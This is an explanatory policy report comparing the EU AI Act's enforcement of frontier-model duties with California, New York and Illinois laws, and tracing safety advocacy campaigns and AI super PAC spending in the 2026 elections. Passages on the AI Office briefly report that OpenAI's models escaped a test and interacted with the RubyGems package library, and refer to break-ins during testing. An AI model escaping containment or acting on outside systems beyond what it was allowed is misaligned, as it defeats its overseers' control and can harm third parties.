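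### Who signed, and who refused

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed all three chapters, as did France's Mistral. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It approved of promoting AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright terms an overreach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). On catastrophic risk, then, xAI accepted the same commitments as its rivals.

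Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His first reason is odd, because refusing leaves Meta with the same duties under Article 55 and less certainty about what the AI Office will accept as proof of compliance. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

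### Dates, powers and fines

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That extension matters less each month because the leading developers replace their models quickly.

The Yicai article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out the Commission's powers. Officials can demand documents and information under Article 91, and can evaluate a model and obtain access to it under Article 92. American testers get such access only when a developer agrees. Under Article 93, officials can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market. No state official has a comparable power under the frontier laws.

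Fines under Article 101 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide information.

The Union's simplification package, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not change this timetable. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* concluded in May 2026 that the package's planned delay would not directly affect the enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The final package postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models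 began on schedule.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

During the first year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers about how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the preferred first step even after August 2026, with formal powers in reserve. A company that cooperates is therefore unlikely to be fined without warning.

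The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and can fine the company for ignoring it.

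The office then turned to the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about them, but officials found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). They wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether any affected organisations were in the Union. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

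The Commission had not fined anyone under these rules by early December, though it may have found at least one missed report. It acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report about an incident in May, when the company's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The reporting duty already applied then, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

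Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, so he may be objecting to the order in which it told the public and the regulator. He wants the office to use its powers more actively and has asked the Commission to give it political backing, money and experts.

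Staffing constrains the AI Office. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even so, the office has a legal right to demand access to a model, a right that California's emergency office lacks.

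### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible defence because the summer's break-ins happened during tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, and that its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for those purposes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that experts disagree on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

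The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this reading some support. As reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The reference to development would add very little if the duties began only at release.

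The Commission's reading works best for a model that a company later releases in Europe, because the Commission can then ask the company how it managed the risks before release. It is much harder to apply to a model that the company never releases. SB 53 is clearer on this point, since it expressly requires a large developer's framework to address models used internally. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the expected investigations could settle part of the question.

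Removing a model from the market would also do little about an accident during testing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators consider restricting models' access to the internet until the provider has fixed the safety problem, a measure directly relevant to how the summer's attacks happened.

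### The European and state duties compared

| Test | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus restriction or recall of a model | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois |
| Who is covered | Providers of models above 10^25 operations or designated by the Commission, whatever their revenue | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue |
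| What they must do | Notify, evaluate, mitigate, secure and report | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents; Illinois adds a yearly audit |
| Who enforces it | The Commission, through the AI Office | Each state's attorney general |
| How it can end | New European legislation | A state repeal, a court ruling or federal preemption |

European law is stronger on most of these tests. It could reach a company like DeepSeek even if its revenue fell below the state threshold. It can also address gradual harm, such as large-scale manipulation, which falls outside the state definitions.

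State laws inform the public better than European Union law does. Developers give the AI Office most of their safety documents in confidence, and the AI Act protects the trade secrets in them. A European researcher may therefore learn more about an American model's dangers from the documents California requires developers to publish than from anything European law makes public. Auditors under Illinois law will also check whether a company kept its promises, while the outside evaluators under the European code only test the model.

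The European rules still leave companies considerable discretion. CSIS notes that most of the frameworks it compared, including the European one, rely on risk thresholds that developers set internally. The AI Office can challenge a lax threshold as inadequate mitigation, but it has not yet publicly done so, and a company could contest the Office's judgement before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

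### Whether one safety framework can serve both

A developer could probably write most of its safety framework once. According to CSIS, researchers at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' published frameworks with the code's safety measures in 2025 and found that they overlapped a great deal. CSIS made its own comparison and found that the code also closely matches the state laws' requirements. The developer could therefore send the same core text on chemical and biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and the protection of model weights to both the EU and California.

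Officials in Europe and California might not accept the same document, even though the required content overlaps. The European version would need additional sections on manipulation and fundamental rights, and the Californian one would have to be safe to publish, with any redactions explained. Deadlines for incident reports also differ. A company would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code but 72 hours in New York from January 2027, if the breach met both definitions.

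CSIS doubts that California copied Europe, despite the overlap between their laws. Biden's 2023 order came before both laws, and its compute threshold became a benchmark for the European negotiators. Some of the same people also worked on the rules on both sides of the Atlantic, and the leading developers lobbied on both. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he helped lead work on the code, and Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of Newsom's expert report, was a vice-chair of the code's transparency group.

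### Brussels or Sacramento first

The European Union was the first to legislate, adopting its AI Act more than a year before Newsom signed California's SB 53. The Act's duties for frontier models took effect five months before SB 53's. Biden's compulsory survey came before both laws, but it only collected information.

If a duty counts as binding only once somebody can enforce it, California, rather than the EU, had the first binding statute on catastrophic risk from frontier models. California's attorney general could seek penalties under SB 53 from 1 January 2026, seven months before the Commission gained its powers to enforce Article 55. During those months a developer risked a small fine if it ignored SB 53, but only its relations with a future regulator if it ignored Article 55. The EU has had the more powerful statute since August 2026.

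European rules are an incomplete substitute for American ones in protecting people in the United States. Americans could keep using a dangerous model even if the AI Office restricted it in Europe. When a company adds a safeguard to comply with European rules, it may well apply it everywhere, since maintaining two versions of a model costs money, but it doesn't have to. A developer can also delay a European launch or skip it. Meta withheld a multimodal Llama model from the Union in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, although that dispute was largely about privacy. OpenAI or Google could afford to postpone one model by a few months, though giving up the whole European market would be very expensive.

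The Trump administration also objects to the European rules. It accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, according to Bertuzzi, and Lutnick made opposing burdensome foreign rules part of CAISI's job. But Congress cannot override the AI Act as it can a state law. American officials can press the Union through trade or diplomacy, but only European legislators can change the Act.

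## Why safety advocates turned to state legislatures

American campaigners for AI safety rules have little say in European law, so in practice they had to choose between Congress and the states. Since 2024 they have put increasing effort into the states. The case for doing so has four premises: Congress won't act in time, laws in a few large states reach every major developer, state laws become the template for a federal one, and an existing law gives its supporters something to bargain with.

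Six groups have done much of this work. Encode, the Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund have all sponsored California's frontier AI bills. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that helps a legislator develop a bill and campaign for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI have focused more on Congress, where they have repeatedly defended states' right to legislate.

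### What advocates asked of Congress

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, thinks the AI safety movement wasted a good opportunity in the spring of 2023. Warnings from Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had alarmed Congress, but the advocates had no concrete policy to offer and no political network to support one.

Green-Lowe's centre opened that June with four volunteers. It later drafted a model law that would have required private audits of the most advanced systems and let a small federal office block a release if the audit was inadequate. In under two years, its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed.

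In 2025 Green-Lowe said he chose Congress over the states because its laws are the hardest to undo. He also doubted that states could stand up to the companies, noting that Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the whole Civil Division of California's Department of Justice had $20 million. His centre closed for lack of funding in June 2025, the same week that the Alliance for Secure AI officially launched, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

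Other groups sought more modest measures from Congress and sometimes succeeded. Green-Lowe said ARI concentrated on moderate bills, such as those funding NIST's voluntary standards and a public computing resource for researchers. Encode takes credit for a provision in the 2025 defence authorisation act requiring a positive human action for any nuclear weapon launch. It also helped pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made deepfake pornography a federal crime. Neither law requires frontier model developers to manage catastrophic risks.

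### When the state work grew

The state campaign began while these federal efforts were still under way. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 in 2024, before the Center for AI Policy failed and Trump revoked Biden's order.

After the veto of SB 1047, the Secure AI Project took the place of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund among the sponsors of SB 53, but some of the same people stayed involved. Nick Beckstead, who founded the Secure AI Project, had been policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. Nathan Calvin, who had explained SB 1047's amendments for the Action Fund, became Encode's general counsel. The Action Fund now lists chip manufacturing, computing security, malicious use and international cooperation as its priorities, which are mostly federal matters. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs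 SB 53* (2025) called the new law the result of a "multi-year campaign".

Lobbying records show that the campaign spread to Republican states in early 2026. Encode and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists from the same Nebraska firm within days of each other in January and together spent nearly $50,000 there by mid-March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). They also registered lobbyists in Utah and Tennessee before Republican legislators introduced safety bills there. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced his bill.

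ARI turned to the states later, announcing a programme in September 2026 that covered all 50 states, with a dozen new staff. Its president, Brad Carson, said that the states could "no longer be treated as a secondary front" (Rocco, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*). He explained that the industry was already investing heavily in state politics.

Some advocates have also turned to state courts. In November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against several leading developers, seeking to freeze new models. The nonprofits relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the older laws that the state's attorney general used against OpenAI the same month.

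The groups kept working at the federal level after they turned to the states. Seven of the ten people on Encode's staff list work in Washington, while one is in Sacramento and one in Boston. ARI has hired more federal lobbyists, Legis1 reports, and in August 2026 it released its own governance framework. In *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), published the same month, Caleb Knapp urged Congress to pass a federal law. Knapp, a policy manager at the Alliance, had spent the previous year working on the subject with lawmakers and their staff. ARI began working in the states only after three of them had enacted laws.

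### Who pays for the campaign

Encode lists the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. It doesn't accept money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 most of its funding came from billionaire Pierre Omidyar's philanthropies, according to the Washington Examiner.

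The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Beckstead spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker associated with Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major Democratic donor. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, treats these connections as evidence of a left-wing campaign in Republican states. The connections don't show that the bills, which Republican legislators introduced, are left-wing. But it is fair to complain that the group keeps its donors secret when its main demand is that companies disclose more.

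### Do the premises hold?

Safety advocates turned to the states partly because they expected Congress not to act, and so far Congress has not imposed binding duties on frontier developers. Encode's July 2025 press release promoting SB 53 included a sponsor's appeal for California to act given "inaction from the federal government". Tech Brew's *What to expect from state AI bills* (2025) reported the same month that observers agreed regulation would come through the states.

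Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly, told TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025) that New York passed about 774 bills in 2023 and Congress passed 27. This comparison exaggerates the difference in speed, because Congress packs many measures into a few large acts. Encode's nuclear provision, for example, was one item in a defence bill. Green-Lowe's 406 meetings are better evidence, since he was asking specifically for rules on catastrophic AI risk and did not get them.

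The second premise is that a few states are enough. Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Withdrawing from all three would be very expensive for a developer. But California alone is enough to get developers to publish safety frameworks, so the later states matter more for what they add, such as the Illinois audit, and for showing that California was not an exception.

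Good evidence supports the third premise, that state laws become a template. The draft bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 used California's $500 million revenue threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call. It also kept California's 15-day and 24-hour reporting deadlines. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

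OpenAI recommends the same route, which it calls "reverse federalism". Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes a national framework built on the requirements that state frontier AI laws share. In April 2026, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that the three states could help create a de facto national direction. Large developers can meet these requirements fairly easily, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the framework would make anyone much safer.

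The premise that state laws give safety advocates bargaining power is the hardest to check. Companies facing several state laws would want Congress to replace them, and would have to accept federal duties in return. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* predicted this in December 2025, when two attempts at preemption without a meaningful federal standard had just failed. It forecast that the industry would concede far more in the next round.

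The June 2026 draft fits the prediction, since it paired preemption with twice-yearly audits and penalties of up to $1 million a day. But Anthropic had introduced Mythos in April, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in the whole policy debate to that announcement. Fear of the new models might have produced a tougher federal bill even if the states had done nothing. The state laws probably explain the bill's contents better than its timing.

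### How the campaigns work

Advocates reuse bills and adapt them to each state. The Washington Examiner found that the Nebraska and Utah bills were strikingly similar. Both would have required companies to publish safety plans and imposed consequences on those that didn't. Nebraska's covered firms that operate chatbots, and Utah's added child protection to public safety. The lobbyists came before the bills, which suggests that the groups brought the idea, although the Secure AI Project says that much of the interest comes from elected officials who approach it.

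Passing a law in one state also gives supporters an argument for passing one in the next. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025) cited it in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act* to press for their own RAISE Act, which was still waiting for Governor Hochul's decision.

The coalitions extend well beyond people who worry about losing control of AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists more than 50 supporters, though Encode appears three times under slightly different names. The supporters include the state's labour federation, the service employees' union, an ironworkers' council, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Parents Television and Media Council, and the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers.

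SB 53 included provisions that benefited several of these supporters. It protected whistleblowers and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Three of the consortium's fourteen seats go to labour organisations. The cluster is to be at the University of California if possible, and the university also registered its support for the bill. CalCompute had been in SB 1047 too, and Economic Security California Action (2024) made it a main selling point when the state Senate passed that bill. The group is at least as concerned about the market power of large technology companies as about catastrophe. While SB 53 was in the Assembly, the group was also sponsoring a bill against what it called tech-driven tactics that raise the cost of living.

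Covering only the largest firms helps hold such a coalition together. Start-ups have less reason to object, and a legislator can vote for the bill without appearing to regulate every business that uses a chatbot. Bores described RAISE as applying only to the very largest builders. But this approach leaves small developers uncovered, a gap that trade associations criticised in SB 53.

### What the polls measure

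Polling is the other main tool. Encode commissioned a poll in Utah that found broad support for Fiefia's bill, then cited it in mass text messages urging voters to contact their representatives. In Tennessee, Encode and the Secure AI Project run a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which has relied heavily on its own commissioned poll.

Polls with published numbers show a public that is worried about AI, but they say little about frontier laws:

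| Poll | Question or subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feelings about AI's potential | 52% more concerned than excited |
| Pew Research Center | Government oversight of AI | 67% doubt it will be sufficient or timely |
| OnMessage Strategies, 5–9 March 2026 | A candidate who protects minors, or one who wants no AI restrictions | 77% prefer the first |
| Morning Consult for ARI, July 2026, more than 2,200 registered voters | Stricter rules or limits on building data centres | 71% in favour |

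The Pew figures appear in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an opinion piece against preemption. The OnMessage figure comes from The Daily Signal's *Pro Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (2026), and the data-centre poll comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News*.

The OnMessage question makes a large majority almost inevitable, because few voters would choose a candidate who wants no restrictions over one who protects children. It leaves out a candidate who wants a single federal rule, whom most opponents of state laws would support. None of the four questions covers safety frameworks, incident reports or mass-casualty risks, or whether a state or Congress should act. Legislators can probably conclude from the polls that voting for AI safeguards is unlikely to lose them votes. In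 Utah, however, the White House's opposition mattered more than that reassurance.

### Whether state bills provoked preemption

Campaigners may have provoked some of the federal backlash by seeking state rules on how models are developed. While SB 1047 was still before the legislature, a commentary in Lawfare cited it in arguing that Congress should preempt such rules, because a rule in any one state would affect development nationwide. Developers also had good reason to fight these rules, though they might have ignored a state law on deepfakes.

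But other state laws would have provoked the industry anyway. The same commentary discussed Colorado's law on bias in automated decisions, which applied to many businesses that do not make AI. The ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have blocked nearly every kind of state AI law, so its backers were aiming at more than frontier bills.

That breadth gave the safety groups allies they could not have recruited on catastrophic risk alone. Encode ran a coalition of more than 200 organisations against the moratorium, according to AI News' *California's new AI safety law shows regulation and innovation don't have to* (2025). ARI and its partners gathered more than 25,000 petitions in two weeks, MacKenzie reports. When preemption came up again in the annual defence bill, 280 state lawmakers from 43 states, including 103 Republicans, signed a letter against it (Americans for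 Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*).

This coalition may now be harder to keep together. The FRONTIER Act, which followed the June draft, narrowed preemption to catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026). Under that bill, parents' groups would keep their state laws on chatbots and children, but safety groups would lose the laws they had worked for. Trahan introduced the bill with Obernolte even though a petition supported by Encode and ARI, with more than 3,800 Massachusetts signatures, had asked her not to cosponsor a ban on state AI laws.

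### Whether compromise locked in weak rules

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls SB 53 a good first step but criticizes its lack of audits, minimum standards and emergency powers.

The sponsors knowingly accepted a weak law. Encode told CalMatters (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*) that Newsom's office had helped shape the final amendments. After the veto of SB 1047, the sponsors had reason to think a stronger bill would fail again. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest proposals failed and more moderate ones became law.

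However, a weak law in one state can weaken stronger bills elsewhere. New York's legislature had passed a version of RAISE that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would have barred the release of models posing certain risks. In November 2025, ARI presented that version as better than SB 53. A month later, Hochul secured a milder rewrite modelled on SB 53. Without SB 53 to copy, she might have vetoed the bill, but she might also have accepted something stricter.

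Illinois is the best answer to this objection, because it started from the same template and added an audit within a year. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, would like to go further and have outsiders judge when a model is ready for release. He told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something risky.

States can keep revising their laws because their legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year. ARI's paper points out that Congress may take years to update a law even when everyone agrees that it should. SB 53's weaknesses would therefore do more lasting damage in a federal statute that also stopped the states from going further. Carson made this objection to the June draft, saying it would turn the floor into a ceiling. That draft did at least require auditors to judge whether a framework was adequate.

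### Whether the states drew effort away from Congress

The Center for AI Policy, the group most committed to a strong federal law, ran out of money and closed while state campaigns were growing. Its closure is weak evidence that safety advocates turned to the states, because nobody has shown that its funding went to state work instead. Green-Lowe blamed donors for preferring research to advocacy of any kind, and the group's own hiring mistakes contributed.

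Working in both places has drawbacks for the groups. Knapp complains that Washington is using political capital on arguments about federalism when it could be working on oversight, and advocates who organise petitions against preemption have less time to promote a federal bill. State campaigns can also be unpleasant. OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin for all documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on the company, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

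State lobbying is cheap. Two groups spent a total of $50,000 on it in Nebraska, a considerable sum for a state capitol but about a five-hundredth of what Meta spent on lobbying in 2024.

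## Election money for and against legislators who back these laws

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them, so it buys its own advertisements. Citizens Union's *Super PACs in the 2025 New York City General Election* (2025) notes that super PACs may coordinate with each other. Each of the two main AI networks has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but a donor can be a nonprofit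 that does not disclose its own donors, and both networks include such a nonprofit.

### Leading the Future and Meta

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a stated $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to support friendly candidates from both parties in state and national politics, and to oppose those it thought were holding back the AI industry. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, with which it shares a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker of technology money. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told WIRED that it wanted a national framework that would "avoid the patchwork of states".

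Four people supplied nearly all of the group's early money. Its lead committee had reported raising $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that in April the group announced a total of more than $140 million. That figure included affiliated groups, presumably among them its nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

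The lead committee funds Think Big, which works on Democratic races, and American Mission, which works on Republican ones. As of 22 November, White's tracker listed $37.3 million of spending in 50 federal races. Half supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and the remaining 22% paid for attacks on Bores. The network also funded a committee backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to KERA News (2026).

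The recipients of the money are harder to identify. In May the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Think Big and American Mission were unlawfully concealing whom they paid. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

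Meta set up its own committees to work in state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, another tracker, lists Forge the Future for Texas state races and Making Our Tomorrow for Illinois. Meta's committees had spent $1.9 million by June 2026. Two more, American Tech Excellence with $45 million and META California with $20 million, were still dormant. Small sums can influence a state legislative race, so Meta could have intervened in many more of them by then.

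### Public First and Anthropic

Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs Public First, a network created to counter Leading the Future. He leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC. Public First Action is the parent nonprofit of both PACs.

Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026. Anthropic said the group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", KERA News reported. Anthropic barred the use of the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Even with this condition, a group that gets $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

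Carson told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that Public First Action had raised $30 million before Anthropic's gift. The group said it had raised a total of $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Transformer found that the nonprofit supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by 30 September, so most of the original donors remain unknown. Anthropic's employees had openly contributed about $3.2 million by 22 October, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

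By 1 December the network's two party committees had reported spending $26.4 million for or against 16 candidates. Bores accounted for 57% of it.

### The Bores primary

Bores ran to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district, a wealthy and very Democratic part of Manhattan. The Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect decide the seat.

Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million for him. Smaller committees also spent money to support him, including You Can Push Back, which was funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor. Published totals differ by a few million dollars, but Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by about two to one. Transformer found that by early June, Anthropic employees had given $186,000 directly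 to his campaign and OpenAI employees had given $57,500, although OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the attacks on him.

The best-known attacks were about immigration rather than AI safety. They said that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at the software company Palantir building technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and accused him of "powering their deportations". He told TechCrunch that he had quit in 2019 specifically because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's donors, so the committee is unlikely to have opposed Bores because of the company's contracts. Immigration was a better subject than AI safety for an advertisement aimed at Manhattan Democrats.

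The network chose its themes the same way in Texas. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment only as a way to "defeat China". Gober won his party's nomination. Voters in both places could have watched these advertisements without learning what the sponsor wanted from Congress.

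Bores's opponents criticised him over the money supporting him. In a debate on 4 June, his fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to his technology backers, Fortune (2026) reported. Another candidate, Jack Schlossberg, told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Vlasto said Anthropic and its allies were trying to buy the seat. Carson objected to describing the contest as a fight between two companies, and said it was between "two philosophical movements" that both had wealthy supporters.

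GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026), an early March memo promoting a third candidate, reported a survey of 500 likely voters in which Bores and Lasher tied at 11%. By early June, Lasher led Bores by 22% to 20% in an Emerson College poll, according to West Side Spirit's *NY-12 Candidates Battle It Out at “Fiesty” Democratic Debate* (2026). A Siena poll for AARP had Lasher ahead by 32% to 21% among voters aged 50 and over. Lasher won the primary with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

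### Did the money beat him?

The result doesn't show whether Think Big's spending against Bores decided the race, because Lasher had other advantages. Most of the Democratic establishment backed him, and he had once worked for Nadler, who chose him as his successor. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also contributed $10 million to help him, more than Think Big spent against Bores, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

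Nathan Calvin of Encode, who wanted Bores to win, argues that Leading the Future's attacks helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the group got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. The polls fit this account, but they also fit simpler explanations. As undecided voters made up their minds between March and June, Lasher's support rose by just as much as Bores's, and millions of dollars were spent promoting Bores during the same period.

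The polls also came too early to measure the last attacks on Bores. Transformer's count of 4 June put Think Big's spending against him at about $4.2 million, and Think Big's own *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, put it at $6.5 million. A late advertisement might have cost him a few thousand votes or prompted a few thousand more people to vote for him.

Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on building data centres, so if Leading the Future wanted to keep the act's supporters out of Congress, it failed. Carson said before the vote, "We win either way." He had an interest in saying so, with $15 million at stake, but he was right about the policy. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

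### Wiener, Fiefia and the other targets

Leading the Future did not treat every author of a frontier AI law this way. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran in the same year for the San Francisco congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. By the committee's stated aims, he was at least as natural a target as Bores. Transformer's tracker shows that, up to 1 December, Think Big spent nothing against him and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent nothing for him. Perhaps Leading the Future thought that one example would be enough, or that attacking a well-known San Francisco politician with technology money would only help him. Either way, his case is evidence against the idea that the network systematically punishes the sponsors of these laws.

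Doug Fiefia's race in Utah is better evidence about state legislators. Fiefia, whose transparency bill the White House had opposed, ran for the state Senate and made AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money a campaign issue. Axios reported that he won in June and said he would keep working on AI policy. His win shows that a Republican in a conservative state could defy both the industry and a Republican White House on AI and still win a state Senate race, though it doesn't show that voters cared about frontier models.

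Meta's committees were active in state politics in Texas and Illinois but drew less national attention than the Bores race. By June they had spent less than a quarter of what Think Big spent against Bores alone.

### The November record

Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). That probably affected the two networks' results more than anything about AI did, because both had backed many Republicans. These are some of the competitive races in which one of the networks had spent money, with results from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The South Carolina figure is the later count from White's tracker.

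| Race | Network's position | Amount | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $5.2 million | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | Lost in November |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | Lost in November |
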